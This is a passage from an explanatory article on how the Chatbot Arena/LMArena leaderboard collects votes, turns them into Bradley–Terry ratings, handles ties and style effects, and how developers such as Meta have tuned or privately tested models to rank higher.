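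With this timing, the decision to skip cannot depend on what the two models wrote, so skipping doesn't filter out long plans or programs that are hard to check. The people who accept may still differ from those who decline, and they may be working on easier tasks. But the same kind of user judges every model, as a fair comparison requires.

This protection has two gaps. First, users know which model they have been chatting with, and those who are happy with it may see little point in a comparison. Scale AI's statistical model includes a term for whether a model is the one the user was already chatting with, which should capture at least part of any such effect. Second, users can accept the comparison, read the answers and leave without voting, as they can on Arena.

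Leaving at this later stage might help explain why Scale AI found that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Impatient users may give up on slow answers without voting, so that the votes on slow models come mostly from people who don't mind waiting. Scale AI suggested that users might associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but noted that factors it did not measure could be responsible.

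### Other sets of buttons

A site can also change how often people choose neither answer by changing the buttons. Zheng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *FlagEval-Arena*, describe a voting site for a mainly Chinese-speaking public. They suspected that some people press "tie" because they see a small difference and don't want to overstate it. Their site therefore lets voters call an answer either "better" or "much better", which makes six choices with the two buttons for a tie and for two bad answers. They compared the results with a sample from Chatbot Arena:

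| Vote | Chatbot Arena | FlagEval-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| First answer preferred | 31.59% | 41.02% |
| Second answer preferred | 32.50% | 44.07% |
| Tie | 18.75% | 8.64% |
| Both are bad | 17.16% | 6.27% |

Only 15% of votes on FlagEval-Arena went to neither answer, compared with 36% on Chatbot Arena. Zheng, Xuan and colleagues think the new buttons are the most likely cause. However, the sites also differ in their languages, models and users, and about two thirds of the prompts in FlagEval-Arena's sample were requests for information. A milder button for preferring A could plausibly turn ties into votes for A, but it is less clear why it would cut rejections of both answers by almost two thirds. Easier questions could explain some of that drop.

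Recording the strength of preferences added little to the ranking. Zheng, Xuan and colleagues gave a "much better" vote full weight and a "better" vote a weight halfway between that and a tie, then found no notable difference when they ignored strength. The main gain was more decisive votes, some of which may be less informative than the ties they replaced. For example, a reader who can't tell which date function works can now vote "better" for B because they slightly prefer its heading.

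NVIDIA's voting tool offers more options, with two strengths of preference for either response, a tie, "both bad" and a skip. This suits annotators who have instructions and time, but on a public site each extra button gives voters one more thing to consider.

Some sites remove choices instead. TTS Arena, which compares synthetic voices, asks listeners to pick the one that sounds more human and allows "one choice, no skips" (TTS Arena, *Voting*). Copilot Arena, which compares code suggestions inside an editor, has no tie option either. Forcing a choice gives a result from every vote, but that result is close to random when people can't tell the difference. TTS Arena also prevents listeners from voting until they have heard enough of both clips. A similar rule would be valuable for code, but Arena could not easily apply it to the date functions, because people usually run such code somewhere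 else.

On Judge Arena, people compare two AI models that each grade a piece of writing. In *Add "both bad" option*, ChuckMcSneed asked the site to copy Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" button because the models were "horrible". Another user gave a clearer reason, saying that both AI judges sometimes awarded four or five marks out of five to something that deserved two, and voters had no way to report it.

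A member of Atla, the company behind Judge Arena, replied that A, B and "tie" already cover every possible result without overlapping. The member argued that if the site added "both bad", people could just as well ask for "both good" and "both mediocre", and voting would become slower and less clear. SEAL Showdown offers "both good" and "both bad" instead of a plain tie, so a voter who finds two answers equally mediocre has to decide which label is less wrong.

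Atla's argument is sound if the only aim is to rank the models. As the second user pointed out in reply, the three buttons are not enough if the aim is also to find out whether the models are any good. If every model fails a hard task, the votes will all be ties, just as they would be if every model had solved it. This is a serious loss for programming, since two functions that both crash would leave the same record as two that both work.

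Chen and colleagues suggest asking voters in every battle which answer is better and, separately, whether each one is acceptable. A voter could then report that A is better even though neither is acceptable. In the example with the date functions, the win rate would still be 51.5%, but if everyone who ran the code and chose A also marked B as unacceptable, at least 27% of voters would have rejected B. Someone choosing between the two models could then see that something was wrong with one of them. However, every battle would require more clicks, and most people already seem to leave the site without voting.

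## How votes become ratings

Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking items compared in pairs. The method gives each AI model a strength score and predicts the result of each battle from the difference between the two models' scores. The ratings also depend on choices such as how to count ties and how much weight to give pairs of models that rarely meet.

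### From a rating gap to a win rate

If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, the predicted chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning a vote. A 100-point lead raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%, a 200-point lead to 76% and a 400-point lead to 91%. The scale is defined so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds.

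Gaps near the top of the leaderboard are much smaller than that. The documentation for *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, shows ratings calculated from votes released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash tenth with 1,061. That 63-point gap predicts a 59% win rate for Pro, so voters would still prefer Flash in about two out of five battles without ties. Grok 4, in third place, led ChatGPT-4o, in fifth, by 15 points, which predicts a win rate of 52%.

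Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the organisers have to choose a reference point for the scale. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Chatbot Arena did this by giving an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a rating of 1,114. A rating of 1,400 for chat therefore doesn't indicate the same level of skill as a rating of 1,400 for web development.

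### Fitting the ratings to the votes

Under Elo, the system Chatbot Arena started with, ratings change after every battle:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. If A leads B by 100 points and K is 10, a win earns A 3.6 points and a loss costs it 6.4. The latest battles have the most influence, and the same votes in a different order produce different ratings. That suits chess players, who improve or decline, but a fixed version of an AI model should stay the same. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, add that scores updated in this way do not converge to the models' true strengths, even if such strengths exist, while scores fitted to all the votes together do.

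Arena now fits all the votes together. The software starts with provisional ratings and uses the formula to work out how probable each recorded vote was. It then adjusts the ratings until the votes as a whole are as probable as possible. In symbols, it looks for the ratings that maximise the sum over all battles of

y × log P + (1 − y) × log(1 − P),

where P is the predicted chance that the first model wins, and y is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not.

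If every vote has the same weight, the best-fitting ratings make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. For example, a model that won 620 of its 1,000 battles needs a rating that predicts 620 wins against the opponents it met. The stronger those opponents were, the higher that rating has to be.

The same calculation can compare models that have never been paired in a battle. If A beats B in 60% of battles and B beats C in 60%, each rating gap is about 70 points. A therefore leads C by about 141 points, and the formula predicts that A would win 69% of battles between them.

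### Margins of error

A different sample of voters would have produced slightly different ratings, so Arena publishes a confidence interval with each one. For years it calculated these intervals by bootstrapping. The software repeatedly drew a new set of votes at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ratings to see how much they varied. In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues preferred a direct formula because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the leaderboard switched to a direct formula in July 2025 and that the two methods gave very similar results.

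In the July 2025 data, the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 6 points either way. For Grok 4 it was 15, probably because the model was new and had fewer votes. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, Grok 4's 15-point lead over ChatGPT-4o has a margin of about 16 points, so the lead is slightly too small to establish which model people preferred.

Since November 2025, Arena has also published a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks that a model's interval allows. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's own. Among the ten models in the July data, Grok 4 would have had a spread from second to eighth, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's best and worst ranks would both have been first.

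### Correcting for uneven pairings

Chiang and colleagues select each pair of models with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow that pair's confidence interval. A pair with 100 votes is therefore about 1,000 times as likely to be selected as a pair with 10,000 votes and equally variable results.

Uneven pairing can distort the ratings. A model that does unusually well against particular opponents will look stronger if it meets them often. To correct for this, Chiang and colleagues divided each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair. If one pair has a 2% chance of selection and another has 0.2%, a vote on the second pair counts ten times as much.

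LMArena adopted an improved version of this weighting in July 2025. According to the changelog, the confidence intervals became wider because a few heavily weighted votes can now change a rating substantially.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which sets out its leaderboard policy, states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". The claim is reasonable for the choice of pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of meeting. If Arena retires one model before another arrives, there are no votes between the two to reweight, and the comparison depends entirely on opponents they have in common. The weights also adjust only the votes Arena has, so they can't correct for people who leave without voting.

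The same policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard, and Arena says it typically collects more. A thousand decisive votes against evenly matched opponents give a margin of error of about 22 points either way, which is more than the rating gap between Grok 4 and ChatGPT-4o.

### What a tie is worth

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for ties, so whoever calculates the ratings must decide how to count them. Early Chatbot Arena code counted both "tie" and "both are bad" as half a win for each model. A commenter quoted the relevant lines in *Human level representation?*, a Hugging Face discussion started by the user ehalit. A later version, which Huang and colleagues reproduce, counted each win twice and each tie as one win for each model. Both methods give the same ratings.

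It is less clear how Arena handles ties today. When LMArena published the software behind its current leaderboards, its announcement described the Bradley–Terry fit and the reweighting but gave no rule for ties. The changelog does give a rule for the battles that Arena inserts into direct chats, which have counted towards the leaderboard since May 2026. Users can skip these battles, and Arena discards any they skip, so every remaining vote is for one of the two answers.

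Suppose that 100 battles between A and B produce 40 votes for A, 25 for B, 15 ties and 20 votes for "both are bad". If both kinds of undecided vote count as half a win, A's win rate is

(40 + 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 20) / 100 = 57.5%.

If only the 65 decisive votes count, it is 40 / 65 = 61.5%. The same votes give three different leads:

| Treatment of the undecided votes | A's win rate | A's lead in rating points |
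|---|---|---|
| Ties and "both are bad" count as half a win | 57.5% | 53 |
| Ties count as half a win, "both are bad" is left out | 59.4% | 66 |
| Both are left out | 61.5% | 82 |

A hundred battles are too few to establish that A is ahead. The 95% interval for its lead runs from about −3 to +108 points in the first row and from −5 to +168 in the last. But the 29-point difference between the estimated leads in those rows comes from the scoring alone, so more votes would not remove it.

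If undecided votes were equally common for all models, half-win scoring would shrink every rating gap but mostly preserve the order. It can change the order when some models have more undecided votes than others. For example, two models might each win 60% of their decisive votes against the same opponent, with 20% of all votes undecided for the first model and 50% for the second. Half-win scoring would then put the first model 56 points above that opponent and the second only 35. A good programming model could be rated lower for this reason if its users mostly sent requests so easy that the opponent also got them right.

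Half-win scoring also gives two bad answers the same score as two equally good ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database entry for a set of Arena votes, scores a tie as 0.5 but "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss. Under that rule, A would have 47.5 points from the 100 battles and B would have 32.5. The total is 20 points short of 100 because voters judged both answers bad in 20 battles. The standard Bradley–Terry calculation requires the two scores in every battle to add up to one, so it can't use these numbers directly.

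A commenter in ehalit's discussion suggested getting round this by counting each "both are bad" vote as a win for an imaginary perfect AI, which would have its own place on the leaderboard. Readers could then see how far the real models fell short of it. But it is unclear what should count as a real model's win over the imaginary one, because neither a decisive vote nor a tie shows whether the answers were acceptable.

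### Ignoring draws

Tang and colleagues found that ignoring draws slightly improved prediction. They tested four rating systems on three sets of Chatbot Arena battles: 106,000 between text models, 24,000 between models that search the web and 30,000 between models that interpret images. The systems were Elo; Glicko-2, a chess system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is; TrueSkill, which Microsoft used to match players on Xbox Live; and a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after each battle.

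For each system, they went through the battles in chronological order, predicted whether each would be a win, a loss or a draw, and then updated the ratings with the actual result. They predicted a draw when the difference between the two models' chances of winning was below a threshold, which they set using the first 5% of battles. They then repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws, but they still predicted draws.

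The average gain was largest for Elo, at 3.0%, followed by 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. These relative gains are very small in absolute terms. On the search battles, for example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. But the improvement was fairly consistent, and Tang and colleagues did not bias the test in its favour, since they set the threshold for predicting a draw using ratings that included draws.

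They suggest that Elo may have gained most because it does not track uncertainty. However, their step-by-step version of Bradley–Terry does not track it either, and its update rule is almost the same as Elo's. The size of their updates may therefore explain much of the difference between those two. Arena fits all its votes at once and uses none of the four systems in this form, so the study is only indirect evidence about how Arena should treat ties.

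Dropping draws also discards information. If two models draw far more often with each other than with any other model, that is some evidence that they are close.

### Giving ties their own parameter

Statisticians have long been able to model ties without counting them as half-wins. They add a parameter for how readily people call a tie and estimate it together with the ratings. Let r be 10^((R_A − R_B)/400), the odds of A beating B under the ordinary formula.

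The Rao–Kupper model assumes that people can't separate two competitors unless the difference between them passes a threshold. With a threshold parameter t of at least 1, its probabilities are

P(A wins) = r / (r + t) and P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + t × r),

and the rest is the chance of a tie. When t is 1, ties disappear and the ordinary formula returns. The Davidson model makes the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie proportional to r, 1 and v × √r, where a larger v means more ties.

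The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models can both reproduce the 100 battles exactly if "both are bad" counts as a tie, but they give different leads for A. Rao–Kupper gives t = 2.12 and a lead of 60 points. Davidson gives v = 1.11 and a lead of 82 points, the same as decisive votes alone. Anyone using a calculation designed for ties therefore still has to judge what ties mean.

In both the Davidson and Rao–Kupper models, ties are most common between equally strong competitors. With v at 1.11, Davidson's model predicts that the share of ties falls only from 35.6% for equally rated language models to 32.1% for those 200 points apart. Rao–Kupper predicts a steeper fall, to about 27%. Tang and colleagues also found a weak link between rating gaps and ties, and took this as a sign that ties reveal little about whether two models are equal. But the drop in Davidson's model, about a tenth, is close to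 the largest they found among their most unequal pairs, so their results are compatible with ties that carry some information about how close two models are.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applies both models to Chatbot Arena votes and adds a factored tie model. This gives each pair of chatbots its own tie parameter, built from a small number of hidden factors for each chatbot, instead of using one parameter for all pairs. Frequent ties between two chatbots that usually give the same short answer could then pull their ratings together less than counting each tie as half a win would.

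The factored model matches the recorded votes better than a single tie parameter does. On votes held back for testing, the improvement disappears when the model uses 20 factors, which suggests that the additional factors were fitting noise. The factored model also treats the tendency to tie as a property of the two models being compared, whereas Tang and colleagues found that it depends partly on the prompt.

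### One rating for code and prose

The calculation assumes that one number can describe a model's strength for every prompt and every voter. Suppose that A wins 70% of battles about code and B wins 70% of battles about prose. A leads by 147 points on code and trails by 147 on prose. If half the prompts are about code, the two models have equal ratings. If only 30% are, A's overall win rate is

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%,

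and it trails by 56 points. A programmer who relied on the overall leaderboard would choose B, although A is much better at the work.

The mix of prompts also changes over time. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its direct chats into battles, which according to the changelog have longer and harder prompts and involve more coding. When Arena began to count those votes, a model like A could have gained points without its answers improving.

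These battles also introduced two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the one the user had been talking to. Arena added a term to the rating formula for each bias to estimate its effect and remove it from the ratings. It handles the length and formatting of answers in a similar way. But no such term can make one rating correct for both code and prose, because models' strengths differ between the two.

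Ratings can also mispredict votes when voters judge by different criteria. For example, three equal groups of voters might compare models A, B and C. The first cares about correctness and ranks them A, B, C. The second cares about clarity and ranks them B, C, A. The third cares about brevity and ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three models the same rating, so it predicts 50% for every pair instead of the actual two thirds.

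Chiang and colleagues knew that the formula might not describe real votes exactly, so they chose confidence intervals that remain valid in large samples even when it doesn't. Such an interval shows how accurately the votes determine the best single rating for a model, but even an accurately determined rating may poorly describe the model's results on a particular kind of task.

Arena's main remedy is to publish separate leaderboards. One covers coding prompts. In November 2025 Arena added eight for occupational fields, including software, and one for expert-level prompts. Only 5.5% of all prompts qualify as expert, so, all else equal, the confidence intervals would be about four times as wide as on the full leaderboard. LMArena reports that expert prompts separate the models more sharply, which makes up for some of the lost precision. A coding leaderboard still averages over very different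 requests, from a one-line date function to a complete program.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* describes a more ambitious approach that ranks the models separately for each prompt. It notes that users almost never send identical prompts to different pairs of models. A ranking for one prompt therefore has to rely on votes about similar prompts. For a request to parse dates, for example, the method has to identify which earlier requests were similar in relevant ways.

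### Two votes that decide first place

When two models are almost level, a few votes can determine which one ranks first. Huang and colleagues examined 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena and found that removing two of them, or 0.003%, changed the leader from one preview version of GPT-4 to another. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, because checking every possible set of votes would take far too long. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the ratings. The recalculation confirms every change of rank they report, but the method can miss other small sets of votes that would also change the order.

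Both decisive votes were losses for GPT-4-1106-preview against much weaker models, which ranked 43rd and 45th. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of beating a weaker one, a loss pulls its rating down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up. Even so, removing two such losses would raise the rating of a model with several thousand battles by only about half a point, so the two GPT-4 versions must have been almost level already.

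Huang and colleagues also tested other voting sites, a set of expert judgements and two sports:

| Comparisons | Total | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, judged by an AI model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena, human votes | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
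| MT-Bench, judged by an AI model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis matches | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The paper suggests that MT-Bench was more stable because it used expert judges and carefully chosen questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since the MT-Bench results were also fairly stable when an AI model did the judging. MT-Bench compared only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would make the result stable whoever judged them. Rankings can also be unstable when no judges are involved. Nobody votes on who won a basketball game, yet removing 17 of almost 110,000 games changed the top team.

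These are worst cases, in which someone picks out exactly the votes that matter most. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, and a reader who checked the confidence intervals would have treated the two GPT-4 versions as tied. But the intervals do not always show how fragile a lead is. In some of the arenas, Huang and colleagues found that removing a small share of the votes ended the lead of a model that was alone in first place even after allowing for its interval.

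Arena itself removes far more votes than this before it calculates the ratings. In July 2025 it strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and that September it added one for users with statistically unusual voting patterns. There are good reasons for both filters, and Arena found that a broader overhaul of its filtering in January 2026 changed the rankings very little. But when two models are as close as the two versions of GPT-4, a small change to a filter could reverse their order.

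## How length, formatting and tone affect votes

Voters with no criteria and no easy way to check two answers still have to choose between them. They can see length, layout and tone at a glance, while checking whether a function reads the date 05/11/2026 correctly takes some work. But a longer answer with headings may actually be better, because it explains more or is easier to follow. To separate these possible reasons for a vote, Chatbot Arena's organisers looked for patterns across many votes on answers that differed in style.

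### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to take account of how answers look. Software counts four features of each answer: its length in tokens (the fragments of words that language models work with), its headings, its lists and its pieces of bold text. For each feature x, it then calculates the relative difference between the two answers:

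(x_A − x_B) / (x_A + x_B).

Because of the division, a gap of 20 tokens matters more between short answers than between long ones. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33. The software normalises the four results, which puts them on a common scale, and adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log(P / (1 − P)) = s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄.

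P is the chance that a voter prefers A, and the logarithm is natural. s_A and s_B are the two models' strengths before conversion to rating points. Each z is the normalised difference in one style feature, and each g is a coefficient for how strongly that feature affects votes. The software estimates the coefficients and strengths together.

If two answers match in style, every z is zero and the predicted result depends only on the models' strengths. A style-controlled rating therefore estimates how a model would do if its answers had the same length and formatting as its opponents'.

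The method works only because a model's style varies from battle to battle. If a model wins more often when it writes more than its opponent, the calculation attributes the extra wins to length. If it always wrote twice as much as its opponent, we couldn't tell from the votes whether it was winning because of its length or its content.

### The effects of length and layout

Length had by far the largest effect. LMSYS fitted the formula three times, with different style features included:

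| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The coefficient for length is 0.249, so if two models are equally strong and A's answer is one unit longer on the normalised scale, the odds that a voter prefers A rise by a factor of e^0.249, or 1.28. That gives A a 56% win rate, the same as a lead of 43 rating points would. LMSYS doesn't define the unit, but normalising usually makes it one standard deviation, which would be a fairly ordinary difference between two answers. One extra unit of lists has the same effect as a lead of only about 5 points, and one extra unit of bold text about 3.

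An advantage of 43 points would be enough to move a model several places near the top of the leaderboard.

Lists seem to matter more when the formula leaves out length, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists and the list coefficient absorbs some of the effect of length. Similarly, if longer answers tend to be more complete and the formula has no term for completeness, part of the length coefficient of 0.249 reflects voters' preference for completeness.

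LMSYS began its post by asking why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low when users' experience suggested otherwise. Style control moved both in the expected direction:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
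| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five models in LMSYS's table shared sixth place before the adjustment, so small changes in rating could move a model several places, but Grok-2 mini's fall of twelve places is hard to dismiss. On a separate leaderboard for hard prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to share first place with ChatGPT-4o.

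Arena publishes rankings with and without style control for text, images that users upload, web search and documents, but its web development ranking has no style-controlled version. In August 2025, Arena went back to using the ranking without style control as the default for search, after noticing that style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

### Tone and emoji

By 2025, newer models had become noticeably more expressive. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published that April by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added each answer's tone and number of emoji to the formula. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbots' tone in the conversations into five categories, from very negative to very positive.

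Voters preferred a positive tone, but only slightly once the formula accounted for other features. The coefficient was +0.029 for a very positive tone, +0.015 for positive, −0.026 for neutral and −0.043 for negative. The coefficient for length was much larger, at 0.238. Emoji had almost no effect of their own (−0.004), so a model that wins with cheerful, emoji-filled answers is probably not winning because of the emoji.

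The effect of tone looks much larger in the raw win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to 0.56 on the scale of the coefficients, more than ten times any tone coefficient. The units may not match exactly, but most of the raw advantage probably comes from something other than tone. For example, newer models tend to be both more cheerful and more capable, and they would often beat older ones regardless of tone.

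Surprisingly, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suggest that this is because users sometimes ask for an insult ("Roast me") and enjoy getting one.

The sample answers that LMArena published with the analysis suggest another reason. The very negative answer bluntly but correctly tells a user that Egypt has never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense. The negative answer lectures the user about the wording of a riddle, then wrongly says that Sally has seven sisters instead of one. Two samples can't establish a pattern, but voters who marked down an answer like the second may have objected to the mistake.

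Controlling for length, formatting, tone and emoji lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style.

### What style control cannot remove

In the earlier example with the date functions, A's overall lead was only about 10 points. If B's answer were one unit ahead on all four style features, style control would add 56 points to A's lead, for a total of about 67. But A led by 382 points among the voters who ran the code. The adjustment compensates for B's length and layout but not for the readers who believed that B worked, because the formula has no term for the bug.

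Style control can also miss flattery. Suppose a user asks whether a function they wrote is sound, and one answer praises it while the other points out a bug. If both answers are the same length and have no formatting, style control doesn't change the result. Controlling for tone would reduce the advantage of gushing praise, but calm agreement with a mistaken user would count as neutral.

Style control can also remove too much. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The formula subtracts the average benefit of extra length, whether the extra text was padding or a useful explanation. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational, and it planned randomised trials, which could show voters the same content in different formats.

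Arena has since become more relaxed about style. In July 2026, when it launched a ranking based partly on factual accuracy, it argued that rewarding style is not a mistake because clear communication is part of a chatbot's job. It was more worried that stylish writing hides errors.

### Do voters miss the errors?

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji planted flaws in machine-written answers and asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji knew which answers were wrong because they had planted the flaws, but Arena's operators usually don't know this. The study dates from Chatbot Arena's first months, and its raters judged answers to other people's questions. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so they might do better.

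More recently, Surge AI reviewed 500 leaderboard votes from real battles, where nobody had planted errors, and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle about *The Wizard of Oz*, the winning answer invented a quote from Dorothy. Surge AI sells human-labelled data and so has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers judge badly, which makes its review better evidence that volunteers sometimes pick the wrong answer than of how often they do.

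Arena's own data are more extensive. For the 2026 factuality ranking, software extracted more than 1.3 million factual claims from about 130,000 text battles, and AI agents searched the web to estimate the probability that each was true. By these estimates, about 87% were true. The average answer contained five claims. If errors occurred independently, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.87⁵ = 0.50). Errors probably cluster in some answers, which would make the actual share lower, but voters must still see false claims often.

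Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much people preferred a model and how accurate it was. OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual, and Anthropic's more popular. Arena points out that a long answer full of facts can seem comprehensive and win the vote while introducing errors. However, the correlation compares whole models, so it does not show how often individual voters overlooked a false claim. Voters' mistakes also don't explain all of the weakness, since a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but does not help anyone.

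The new ranking, which users have to switch on, combines human votes and accuracy into one rating per model, weighted 75% and 25% by default. In each battle, the model whose claims have the higher average probability of being true wins on accuracy, and a wider margin counts for more. Because the average treats all claims alike, nine correct background facts can make up for much of the score an answer loses by getting the main point wrong.

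This check would also do little for the date functions. Agents can look up a claim about a programming library's default setting, which is one of Arena's examples. But B's mistake is in how the program handles 05/11/2026, and B's answer may not contain any false sentences.

### The experimental Llama 4

Developers can train a model to suit voters' tastes. In April 2025, Meta announced that "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena. This put it in second place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), but it was not the version people could download.

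LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', with frequent emoticons. In an extreme example from Surge AI, a user asked the time and got bullet points, bold text and emoji but no answer. The organisers said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They promised to tighten their policies. The existing rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted, and Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental".

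LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, had lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth. If Meta's tuning mainly changed how the model presented its answers, that adjustment removed very little of the benefit. The tuning may also have made the answers more useful in ways that voters noticed. Ratings in that part of the table were close together, so the difference in rank exaggerates the difference in quality. Either way, a reader who chose Llama 4 because it ranked second would have downloaded a model that voters liked much less.

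### Private testing and training on Arena data

Meta had tested many versions before choosing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 unreleased Meta models in Chatbot Arena battles shortly before Llama 4 came out, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

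Testing many versions and publishing only the best score gives a developer two advantages, the first of which is luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same image-reading model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was statistical noise, since the confidence intervals overlapped. But a developer who can publish whichever score is higher benefits from that noise.

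The size of the benefit is in dispute. Singh and colleagues used simulations to estimate it, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for the gain from luck alone. A rating based on 3,000 decisive votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 equally good versions would on average score a little over two standard errors too high, or about 14 points. New votes after the release would gradually remove this gain.

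The second advantage of private testing persists as new votes come in. If the versions really differ, the developer learns which one voters like best, and that version should keep winning. Arena replied that any substantial gain "has to come from substantial model improvements", but a version can get better at winning votes without getting better at the task. If one version writes longer comments and another handles more date formats, the one with longer comments will win in private testing whenever most voters read the code without running it.

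Arena's first public reply stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this missed the main point, because developers could still try dozens of versions and keep the other scores secret. Arena did not stop the practice, but it promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, and to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 votes had come in after release. Since September 2025, it has labelled the score of any model that it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but they don't remove the advantage of a version chosen to suit voters' tastes.

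Singh and colleagues also studied what developers gain by training on Arena conversations. They trained a small language model three times, with the same amount of training but different shares of Arena data. They then compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
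|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to Arena. The contrast doesn't settle this, because training on conversations could make a model much better at open questions without helping it pick the right option in a multiple-choice test. Arena objected that Arena-Hard has fixed prompts and no human voters, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. But the organisers built Arena-Hard to predict live rankings, and Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two.

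Arena's later work gives more direct evidence that training on votes raises a model's ranking, though for images rather than text. In October 2026 Arena described training image models on five million of its users' votes, combined with scores from written criteria. One of the models, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on the live leaderboard, although the written criteria may account for part of that rise.

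## Who votes and how often they agree with experts

Developers who train a model on Arena's votes are fitting it to the voters' preferences. Voters are self-selected and unpaid. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest language models, and warned that this could bias the results. Arena now describes its voters as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but its FAQ gives no figures for any group.

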